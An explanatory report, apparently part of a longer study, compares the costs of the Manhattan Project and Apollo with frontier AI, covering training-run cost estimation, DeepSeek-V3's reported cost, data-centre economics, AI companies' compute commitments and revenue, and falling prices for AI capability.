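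Apollo's cost is less settled. Stine uses NASA's figure of $19.4 billion, unadjusted for inflation, about a third of it for the Saturn V rockets. Another NASA publication gives $25.4 billion but doesn't show how the figure was calculated. Analysts disagree about whether to count the earliest studies, the Skylab space station and the joint flight with the Soviet Union.

Estimates of the peak share of GDP vary too. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses the two programmes to estimate how much computing power a national AI project might buy. It takes 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for Apollo, but the Apollo figure covers the whole of NASA. In Stine's figures for the peak year, 1966, NASA's budget was one and a half times Apollo's ($4.5 billion against $3.0 billion), so the wider scope explains only part of the doubling. An AI project "on the scale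 of Apollo" could therefore be the same size as one on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or twice as big, depending on whose Apollo figure one uses.

Stine concluded that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme "may provide some useful analogies for funding" but are of limited use as models for energy policy. Both responded to a threat that policymakers took seriously, and each had a single goal: to build a bomb, or to land astronauts on the moon and bring them back. The government was also the customer, so nobody had to sell the result. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to succeed in a market. The same caution applies to AI, where most customers are also private.

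### What the $2 billion leaves out

The Army Air Forces prepared to deliver the bomb through a separate project, Silverplate, which modified 46 B-29 bombers, trained their crews and supplied the base on Tinian, the Pacific island from which they flew. Brookings puts the project's cost at $76 million in 1996 dollars, less than half a percent of what the bomb itself had cost by then. That sum probably does not include building the aircraft.

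The B-29 was the most expensive American project of the war. By Wellerstein's figures, it cost about $3 billion to develop and produce, about 50 percent more than the atomic bomb. Adding all of that to the bomb's cost would be wrong, since nearly all of the almost 4,000 aircraft had nothing to do with the bomb. The 46 bombers modified to carry it cost about $29 million to build, at roughly $640,000 each. But leaving out the whole $3 billion is also misleading when estimating the cost for a country that would have to develop a suitable bomber. CBO faces the same difficulty with today's dual-use bombers.

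The bomb was not exceptionally expensive by the standards of that war. Brookings estimates that tanks cost more than three times as much and that the project made up well under 1% of what the war cost the United States. But the dollar figure understates how much the project took from a stretched economy. In 1943 it was using about half of the Army's construction labour and steel, and some 500,000 people worked on it in total.

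The largest omission from the Manhattan Project figure is later spending on nuclear weapons. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz, 1998), which presents the results of the Brookings study published as *Atomic Audit*, reports that the United States spent nearly $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons and related programmes from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars. The Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in the same dollars to the end of 1945, or 0.4% of that total. Adding the expected future cost of dismantling weapons and cleaning up waste brings the total to $5.8 trillion.

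About 86% of the spending went to launching, defending against, targeting and controlling the weapons. The explosives were relatively cheap, even though the country made them in large quantities. Producing plutonium, enriched uranium and other nuclear materials from 1948 to 1996 cost $165.5 billion, more than seven times the cost of the Manhattan Project. In 1953 alone, during the expansion after the Korean War began, the government committed almost as much to these materials as the whole wartime project had cost.

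Schwartz called the total "a floor rather than a ceiling", because the government had never tried to track all its nuclear costs. The most uncertain part is the cost of ordinary military units that also had nuclear weapons. The study assumed that 15% of the cost of these forces was for nuclear weapons, which came to $1.2 trillion, more than a fifth of the $5.5 trillion total. Using 20% would have added $400 billion, and Schwartz suspected that the true share in the 1950s and 1960s was closer to 50%.

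The total averages $98 billion a year, which is close to CBO's average of $95 billion for 2025 to 2034 only by coincidence. The older average is in 1996 dollars, which bought considerably more, and it includes missile defence and clean-up, which CBO leaves out.

### Why analysts keep using it

The Manhattan Project was a popular comparison long before the current interest in AI. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) noted that almost every week someone called for a new one, for cancer, AIDS or solar power. The project's success and fame explain much of its popularity as a comparison, but it is also unusually easy to use when comparing costs.

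The Manhattan Project has a known total cost, with a public breakdown by site. Figures this detailed are scarce for other countries' first bombs, and the American sum is a poor guide to what those countries paid, because the United States was paying to be first and to finish quickly. Later nuclear states already knew that a bomb was possible, and some had better methods to choose from. For example, the Manhattan Project had largely given up on separating uranium in centrifuges by 1944, but German and Austrian scientists working in the Soviet Union made the method work after the war.

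The project was also short. Nearly all the work took place within three years, which, as Wellerstein notes, no other nuclear weapons programme has matched. Whether an analyst quotes the total cost or the peak year's cost therefore makes only a modest difference, since the total is a little more than twice the peak. For the arsenal as a whole, the total cost is 56 times the yearly average.

No frontier AI programme has a comparable total, and a company's spending in one year can far exceed everything it spent before. Unlike the Manhattan Project, AI companies also earn revenue from customers, so they can spend far more than the programme costs their investors.

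AI also has no agreed end point. Levin and Maas treat the bomb as a set of engineering problems that teams could work on at the same time, because the physics was mature enough by 1942. The test in New Mexico in July 1945 showed whether the teams had solved those problems. No single test would show that an AI programme was complete. By the time a developer releases a model, which is the obvious place to stop counting, it is usually already spending money on the next one. Even the Manhattan Project's clear end is partly a result of accounting, because the plants kept running after 1946 and their costs moved to the Atomic Energy Commission's accounts.

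## How the cost of training a frontier model is estimated

AI developers seldom publish what a model cost to train, so outside researchers estimate it from how many chips the developer used, for how long, and what those chips were worth. Cottier and colleagues gave the fullest account of this method in 2024, covering models published up to the end of 2023. Their dollar figures are now out of date, but Epoch AI's current estimates are still based on the same two costs, the value the hardware loses during a run and the electricity it uses.

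### The formula

The basic unit is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. A training run that uses 1,000 chips for 100 hours takes 100,000 chip-hours.

The estimate starts with the price of a chip in working condition, which is well above the price of the chip alone. For the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells, Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip's price by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the network that links the servers. Next they allow for age, at their assumed loss of about 28% of a chip's value each year. If *P* is the full price per chip and *t* is the number of years between the chip becoming available and the run starting, the chip's value *V* at the start of the run is

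*V* = *P* ÷ 10^(0.14 × *t*)

The run then uses up part of that value. With *h* for the chip-hours and 8,760 for the hours in a year, the hardware cost *H* is

*H* = *V* × (*h* ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip is losing value when the run begins. It is slightly higher than 28% because the loss slows as the chip's value falls. The difference is negligible for a run of a few months.

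Electricity is simpler. The cost *E* is

*E* = *h* × *w* × *u* × *f* × *p*

where *w* is the rated power of a chip and its share of the server, *u* is the fraction of that power it draws on average (75% for GPUs), *f* is a multiplier that adds the power needed for cooling and distribution (1.1 at the largest technology companies, 1.25 elsewhere), and *p* is the price per kilowatt-hour. The cost of the final training run is *H* + *E*.

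The alternative is to multiply the chip-hours by what a cloud company would charge to rent the chips. This requires one price instead of half a dozen assumptions. Cottier and colleagues used the rates for a three-year commitment, because they requested quotes from cloud companies and found that large customers can pay substantially less than the list price. Rental estimates are still higher than those from the first formula, probably because rent also covers the provider's buildings, idle hours and profit, which that formula omits.

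### One model worked through

BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained the language model BLOOM-176B in 2022 with a French public computing grant. The model was never among the best, but it is a good example because its developers published the number of chip-hours they used, which was 1,161,261 on Nvidia A100 chips. In the calculation below, the start date (March 2022), the power rating and the electricity price are not from Cottier and colleagues, and the last two are rounded.

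| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full price per chip | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Value at the start, 1.58 years on | $30,600 ÷ 10^(0.14 × 1.58) | $18,400 |
| Chip-years used | 1,161,261 ÷ 8,760 | 132.6 |
| Hardware cost | $18,400 × 132.6 × 0.322 | $786,000 |
| Electricity used | 1,161,261 × 0.8 kW × 0.75 × 1.25 | 871,000 kWh |
| Electricity cost | 871,000 × $0.08 | $70,000 |
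| Final training run | $786,000 + $70,000 | $856,000 |

The calculated cost is consistent with Cottier and colleagues' own result, which they give as $0.8 million in one place and $900,000 in another. The calculated cost works out to 74 cents per chip-hour. Their rental estimate for the same run is $1.99 million, or $1.71 per chip-hour.

Buying the 384 chips used to train BLOOM, with their servers and network, would have cost about $11.8 million, fourteen times the cost of the training run. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimate $800 million for the hardware and $40 million for the training run.

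The assumed lifetime of the chips affects the estimate less than one might expect. Spreading the price of BLOOM's chips evenly over five years instead would give a hardware cost of about $810,000, and spreading it over three years would give $1.35 million. Cottier and colleagues found that varying their own depreciation rate within its plausible range lowered costs by 15% or raised them by 10% on average. With faster depreciation, a run uses up a larger share of the hardware's value, but the hardware is worth less when the run begins, so the two effects partly cancel.

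### How far off the estimates can be

Cottier and colleagues could compare their results with independently reported costs for only two models. The BLOOM project had a grant of €3 million, and the final training run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that the run cost about $1.2 million. This is about 40% above their amortised estimate and 40% below their rental estimate. The other model was OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta's engineers logged 793.5 hours of training at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental estimate was $1.5 million and the amortised estimate was $700,000.

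The amortised method underestimated the cost both times. Two models are a small test, and the engineers' hourly rate for OPT was approximate, but the result is consistent with what the formula leaves out. It excludes the building, the data-centre staff, the interest on money borrowed to buy chips, and the purchase of training data. It also counts the cost of chips only for the hours they spend on the run, which leaves out the cost of chips sitting idle between runs.

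The errors are larger for models whose developers disclose less. To measure them, Cottier and colleagues gave each input a range of plausible values and ran a simulation that drew from all the ranges at once. For models trained on GPUs, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, so GPT-4's $40 million could be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million.

The largest source of error is usually the number of chip-hours, which researchers consider accurate only to within a factor of three. When a developer keeps this number secret, researchers estimate the total computation and divide it by the speed at which the chips probably ran. That speed is well below the chips' rated speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

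Prices are the other main source of uncertainty. Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs, which it does not sell. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of a TPU at roughly $5,000, between the cost of manufacturing one (about $2,200 to $2,650) and the price of a comparable GPU (about $10,000 to $12,000). Their estimate of $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra could therefore be too high or too low by a factor of five, and the figures don't show whether it cost more than GPT-4.

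The prices companies pay to rent chips are also private and only occasionally disclosed. SpaceX disclosed in the filing for its share listing, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in two SpaceX data centres, with a lower fee in the first two months. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Converting a monthly total like this into a price per chip-hour requires knowing how many chips it covers.

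### Chips, servers, networks, energy and staff

AI chips accounted for an average of 44% of the cost of a final training run across the frontier models in the study, other server components for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and electricity for 9%. The split between chips and other server components is rough because it is based on price comparisons for only three generations of Nvidia hardware.

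Cottier and colleagues also made a fuller estimate for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, adding the cost of staff and of computing done before and around the final training run. They assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computation as its final run, with a median of 2.2. Including this extra computation raises the estimated hardware cost of GPT-4 from less than $40 million to $90 million. The estimate for GPT-3, which is three years older, is $4 million on the same basis.

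| Part of development cost | Share across the four models |
|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff, including shares in the company | 29–49% |
| Servers, apart from the AI chips | 15–22% |
| Network between servers | 9–13% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

Most of the remainder, roughly a quarter of the total, went on the AI chips themselves.

The staff cost is the weakest part of the estimate. Cottier and colleagues counted the names on each model's technical paper, assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20% of their time on the model, and multiplied by median pay of $330,000 a year. Google listed 941 contributors to Gemini, against 284 for GPT-4, which is largely why staff account for 49% of Gemini Ultra's cost. Much of the pay is in company stock, which is hard to value for a start-up. Without stock, staff account for only 19–33% of the cost of a model. A government laboratory could not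 pay its researchers in stock, so it would have to make up the difference in cash or do without some of them.

### Growth since 2016 and the billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of final training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They fitted the trend to 41 models, each among the ten trained with the most computation at the time of its release. Their June 2024 summary gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

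The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate, because an error that affects every model equally, such as a server mark-up that is too low, doesn't change the trend. Estimates based on rental prices grew at almost the same rate, 2.5 times a year. Excluding models trained on Google's chips made more difference, raising the rate to about 3 times a year.

If training costs grow 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million, a run will cost $1 billion around the start of 2027. This became the paper's best-known forecast, but it is imprecise. The cost at the start of 2027 would be about $560 million if growth were 2.0 times a year and $2.3 billion if it were 2.9 times, before counting any error in GPT-4's own cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected the milestone sooner, saying in April 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single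 run that year.

Public estimates do not yet show such a run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run to date in Epoch AI's database, in 2023 dollars. By July 2026 the record was around $400 million, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have put it near $740 million. Tenfold growth in a little over three years is about a doubling each year, which is the bottom of the 2024 interval.

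The most expensive run on the chart is probably Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In the summer of 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. A run of that size would have taken about 400 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s working at 35% of their rated speed. Renting the chips would have cost $800 million at $2 an hour, or $1 billion at $2.50. The forecast has therefore come close to being right if the run is priced at rental rates, but it looks too high by the amortised measure that Cottier and colleagues used.

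The record may also be out of date. Epoch AI can estimate costs for only some models, and its chart omits secret training runs. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and its successor was already in training in May 2026, according to the SpaceX filing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, well above the rate in the 2024 paper. Two of its other figures imply a similar rate. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, while performance per dollar has improved about 1.5 times a year since 2023, so costs should grow about 3.3 times a year. If costs are rising that fast, a developer has probably already spent more than $1 billion training a model without announcing it.

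### What the final run leaves out

The cost of a final training run excludes the experiments and unreleased models that came before it. The Manhattan Project's $2 billion includes the equivalent spending, such as spending on backup heavy water plants. Comparing the two therefore makes AI look cheaper than it is.

Denain and Wu estimated the gap between research spending and the cost of final training runs at three companies. For the two Chinese companies, they took research spending from share-listing documents and estimated the cost of the final runs themselves. They counted models released about three months after the spending to allow for the delay before release.

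| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Research compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

All three ratios are above 4, the highest multiple that Cottier and colleagues thought plausible. This is partly because they wanted to estimate the computation behind one model, while a company's research budget also pays for basic research and future models. But the difference is large enough to suggest that 2.2 is too low for estimating the cost of a whole programme. Applying OpenAI's 2024 ratio to GPT-4's $40 million would give about $400 million of research compute rather than $90 million, though nobody knows whether the same ratio held two years earlier.

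The shares are approximate. For MiniMax, about 40% of the estimated cost of final runs comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the shares of the other two companies. Z.ai's documents cover only the compute it bought from outside suppliers, so its true research spending was higher and its share for final runs was lower.

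Later training stages add another uncertainty. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further by having it attempt problems and rewarding the successful attempts, a method known as reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu count this as part of the final run. The model has to generate the attempts, and chips run less efficiently when a model is generating text than when it is learning from text. Their article puts that efficiency at 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. At the lower range, the same computation would take several times as many chip-hours. This uncertainty matters more as developers shift more of their training to reinforcement learning.

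AI companies also use their own models as agents that write code and run experiments. This is technically inference, because the models are already trained, but its purpose is research. No estimate of the cost of a final training run includes it. A company could reasonably record it as either research or a general running cost, so two companies' research budgets may not be comparable.

Anthropic's spending gives an idea of the scale of a whole programme. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, which is based on press reports, the company spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on research compute, $2.7 billion on serving customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. The research compute alone cost about ten times as much as the most expensive known training run.

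Anthropic's share-listing documents offer better evidence for 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, less than a third of it on serving customers. If even slightly more than half went to research, Anthropic spent more on research compute in those six months than in all of 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

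If half of that quarter's spending went to research, and a tenth of the research money to final runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic would have spent $500 million on final runs in three months. This is a guess that uses another company's ratio, but it suggests that a billion-dollar run no longer requires an exceptional budget.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known low figure for a Chinese model comes from the technical report on DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek published in December 2024. It reports that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many commentators took $5.6 million to be the cost of catching up with American AI. On 27 January Nvidia's market value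 fell by almost $600 billion.

DeepSeek's figure itself is believable. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to process each piece of text, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per piece, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At the H800 speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu use, a run of this size should cost between $2.6 million and $12 million. DeepSeek's figure is in the lower half of that range, which is plausible for a team known for efficient engineering.

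DeepSeek's researchers said the sum covers the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes staff costs, and it is an estimate of what renting the hardware would cost rather than a record of what the company paid. Readers who compared it with the billions that American companies were spending were comparing one training run with entire research programmes.

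How cheap V3 looks depends on which American figure it is compared with. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 900 times as much on research compute, and about 90 times as much on the final training runs of all the models it released that year. GPT-4's final run would have cost roughly $80 million at rental prices, or 14 times as much as V3's, and OpenAI trained it more than two years earlier on older chips. The comparison with GPT-4 is the fairest, and DeepSeek's achievement is still real by that measure.

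Another country could not have reproduced V3 with $5.6 million either. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 chips, which would cost $63 million to buy even at the $30,600 each that the older A100 cost in the BLOOM example. If DeepSeek divided its research spending in the same proportions as MiniMax or Z.ai, the compute used to develop V3 would have cost $25 million to $45 million to rent, again excluding staff.

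Some of the saving may also have come from relying on work that other companies paid for. Denain and Wu point out that a developer behind the frontier can skip costly experiments by reading what others publish, or by distillation, which means training on the output of a stronger model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose, and DeepSeek of doing the same on a smaller scale. If followers generally save money this way, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, so the data from three companies do not show whether the pattern holds generally.

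In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers reported an even lower cost of $294,000 for turning V3 into R1, based on 147,000 chip-hours at the same $2 each. The figure is accurate, but it covers only the last stage of training, for a company that already had V3, the chips and a team that knew how to use them.

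## What data centres and daily use add to the bill

Most of the money in AI goes on a stock of working chips, which DeepSeek already had when it turned V3 into R1. The most expensive training run with a public estimate cost around $400 million. Four American technology companies expect to spend about 1,800 times as much in 2026 on lasting assets, mainly data centres and their equipment.

Chips last longer than models, and a company can use the same ones for experiments in spring, a final training run in summer and customers' requests in autumn. The number it buys therefore depends on all of this work.

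### One gigawatt, part by part

Analysts usually describe the size of an AI data centre by the electric power it can use, often in gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI has modelled the cost of a typical American site that a large cloud company owns and runs, with one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment.

The calculation starts with the power. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so a gigawatt can run about 7,500 racks, or more than half a million chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of servers by an estimated price, then adds the cost of the network that links them. It estimates the cost of the building from a construction price index for the main American markets, plus 7–10% for liquid cooling. With substations and fibre-optic cables to other sites, the up-front cost comes to $38 billion. Running the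 site costs another $0.9 billion a year.

Epoch AI converts both up-front costs to yearly ones by multiplying each by the share that the owner must earn back every year to recover the cost, plus a return, before the asset wears out. That share is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building. These figures fit a life of about five years for the hardware and eleven to fourteen for the building, if investors expect a return of 6–9%.

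| Part | Up-front cost, $ billion | Yearly cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the chips | 21 | 5.1 |
| Network between servers | 3 | 0.7 |
| Building, substations and outside cables | 14 | 1.8 |
| Electricity, staff, maintenance, land, water and taxes | – | 0.9 |
| Total | 38 | 8.5 |

Epoch AI gives the totals, the two multipliers and the servers' 60% share of the yearly cost. The rest of the split is calculated from these, so each part could be off by a couple of billion dollars. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the up-front cost at $44 billion, with the same $14 billion for everything except the computing hardware. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate from the research firm Bernstein that chip factories receive about $1.1 billion per gigawatt, or 2.5–3% of the total, which implies a similar total of $37–44 billion.

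Electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI assumes that the computers draw 71% of their full power on average, that cooling and losses add 14%, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. That works out to about $590 million a year, or 7% of the yearly total. Epoch AI also assumes that all the power comes from the grid. On-site generators would probably raise the cost.

Running costs are only about a tenth of the yearly total, whereas warships and military aircraft cost a lot to run. The owner of a data centre has committed most of the money by the day it opens, and so has a strong reason to keep the chips busy and sell any spare capacity.

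The least certain assumption is how long the hardware lasts. The yearly cost rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if it lasts three years, and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Depreciation made less difference to Cottier and colleagues' training estimates, but the buyer of a new data centre pays full price for the chips.

### What the technology companies spend

The biggest data-centre builders include Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks their capital expenditure. Its figures imply that the four spent about $250 billion in 2024 and $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which suggests somewhat more than $400 billion for the whole of 2025. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

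| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January, $ billion | Forecast for 2026, made in October, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The four companies spent just over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Their forecasts therefore leave $205–225 billion for the last quarter, about as much as they spent in the third. Either growth is pausing or the forecasts are cautious. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity. It may spend that money in 2027 instead.

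The guidance for 2027 that Fitzgerald describes was still too early and qualitative to add up to a comparable total. Longer forecasts assume that spending will keep rising. Tuoi Tre News' *AI's race to transform the world before the money runs out* (2026) reports that Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, expects American AI investment of about $9 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That would average more than $1.1 trillion a year, or 3.2% of GDP. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%.

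The companies cannot pay for this growth from their current income for much longer. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure at the four companies and Oracle, another cloud provider, would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

The four companies' $720–740 billion includes spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and delivery, ordinary cloud services, a search engine and social networks. But it leaves out every other company building AI data centres, including Oracle, SpaceX and the Chinese companies. Epoch AI describes AI capital expenditure as approaching $1 trillion a year, so the four companies' total is probably too low as a measure of the whole industry.

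Cloud companies sell much of the capacity to customers, including frontier developers. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports that both companies' cloud businesses grew strongly as demand for AI increased. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic will spend nearly $30 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third.

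By a rough calculation, OpenAI and Anthropic account for at most about a quarter of the roughly $1.4 trillion that the four companies will have spent from 2024 to 2026. In Epoch AI's model, each $8.5 billion of yearly cost supports a data centre worth $38 billion, so just under $80 billion a year would pay for about $350 billion of data centres. The owners' profit reduces that figure, and some of it goes to other suppliers from which OpenAI and Anthropic also rent. Most of the four companies' spending must therefore be paying for other things, such as their own products and research, computing for other cloud customers, and sites that have yet to open.

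### Announced sums and money spent

In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. That would pay for about thirteen one-gigawatt sites at $38 billion each.

The $500 billion is the amount the partners plan to spend, not a record of what they have paid. Construction is easier to check, and Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to date each stage of it at Stargate and other large sites. Spread evenly over four years, the plan would come to $125 billion a year, two and a half times OpenAI's commitment for compute in 2026. The two figures measure different things, because OpenAI mostly rents its compute while the plan is for buying and building. Counting the $500 billion as the cost of OpenAI's models would include data centres that the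 partners may never build, and hardware that will still be in use for other models in the 2030s.

Anthropic's October share-listing documents show how far a company's commitments can exceed its spending, though reporters and analysts took different totals from them. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives the lowest, at up to $567 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, adds up seven contracts to get $630 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives roughly $800 billion.

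The company amended the filing on 2 November. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile from an investment research site, cites a total of $895 billion from the amended version, including short-term commitments and leases that had not yet begun. About half of that falls before 2031, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

| What the figure counts | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure expense, first nine months of 2026 | 18.8 |
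| Commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026 | 69.8 |
| Part of the seven contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel | 441 |
| All purchase commitments and leases | 895 |

So far, Anthropic has incurred only the $18.8 billion, but it will have to pay the $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

Anthropic's capital expenditure was just $482 million in the first half of 2026, because it mostly rented its compute. According to Tully, the company now plans to buy some chips itself and install them in data centres that others operate. Its capital expenditure could then rise sharply even if it used no more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest developers' plans would cost well over their current profits, and possibly more than they could raise by themselves.

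### What customers pay back

Taxpayers bear the full cost of a nuclear arsenal because it earns nothing, while an AI company can recover some or all of its costs from customers. That share can change quickly.

| Anthropic | Revenue, $ billion | Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | Revenue per $1 of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | 2.5 | 4.4 | $0.58 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 |
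| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 |

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.3 billion. Its operating expenses were about $34.5 billion, and revenue from customers covered 96% of them. A year earlier, revenue did not even cover the cost of compute. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that the company lost $42 billion in 2025. An accounting charge made up $34 billion of that loss, but the remaining $8 billion was well above the year's revenue of $4.6 billion.

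The improvement is not steady. Revenue per dollar of compute fell in the third quarter, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices.

Serving customers appears to be very profitable, and research uses up the money. By Downing's figures, Anthropic spent under $3 billion on compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. The comparison leaves out staff and other operating costs, so the true margin is lower. Anthropic also might not keep that margin if it stopped doing research, because customers might soon leave for a rival with a better model.

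Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending, based on press reports, put compute at $6.8 billion. This is fairly close to the total from the filings, which is about $7.4 billion when an estimate for the fourth quarter is added to the nine-month figure.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, which implies that it has used only about $10 billion of investors' money to reach the frontier. This net cost is low because Anthropic has paying customers. A government that built a similar programme only for its own use would have to pay the gross cost, which for Anthropic was more than three times that amount in the first nine months of 2026 alone.

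OpenAI has recovered a smaller part of its costs. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that they show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Revenue therefore covered 38% of costs. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. These figures do not separate training from inference, so OpenAI's spending on each in 2025 is less clear than Anthropic's in 2026.

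Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A new developer should therefore not assume that its revenue will cover its costs just because Anthropic's nearly does.

It is also uncertain whether revenue will repay the investment in both the data centres and the companies that rent them. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American AI sector would need about $3.55 trillion of revenue a year by 2032 to earn a 10% return. That is more than forty times Anthropic's yearly rate of revenue at the end of October 2026, which Sacra estimates had reached $80 billion. The consultancy Bain estimates that builders need more than $4.2 trillion of new revenue over the next five years, and doubts that existing markets can supply it.

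Anthropic's revenue grew thirteenfold in a year, which is a reason for optimism, but much of the investment relies on debt, so the builders need the revenue to arrive on time. The hardware in Epoch AI's model lasts about five years, while Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, told Reuters that earlier technological revolutions usually took about 10 to 50 years to affect productivity.

### The falling price of last year's capability

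The price of a fixed level of AI capability is falling, even as total spending rises. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test for AI models (a benchmark) has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose a ministry spends $100 million a year running a frontier model. If the price kept falling at that rate, the same work would cost $7.7 million the next year and about $600,000 the year after.

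Prices on individual tests can fall much faster or slower than average. Epoch AI found that scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, within eighteen months, only 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, while the average rate would produce a 47-fold fall in eighteen months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that prices fall between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study of two mathematics tests, in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one and 3.2-fold on the other.

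The estimates may overstate the savings on real work, since developers can tune a cheap model to do well on a well-known test without making it as useful as the expensive one. They also measure only the cost of using a model, and the cost of training one may not fall at the same rate. But a buyer willing to be a year behind may not need to train a model. In a review of its research from 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models anyone could download and run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

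Axios points out that spending still rises because people use far more AI as it gets cheaper. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Customers also give models longer jobs, which may involve many requests to read files, run tests and check the model's own work.

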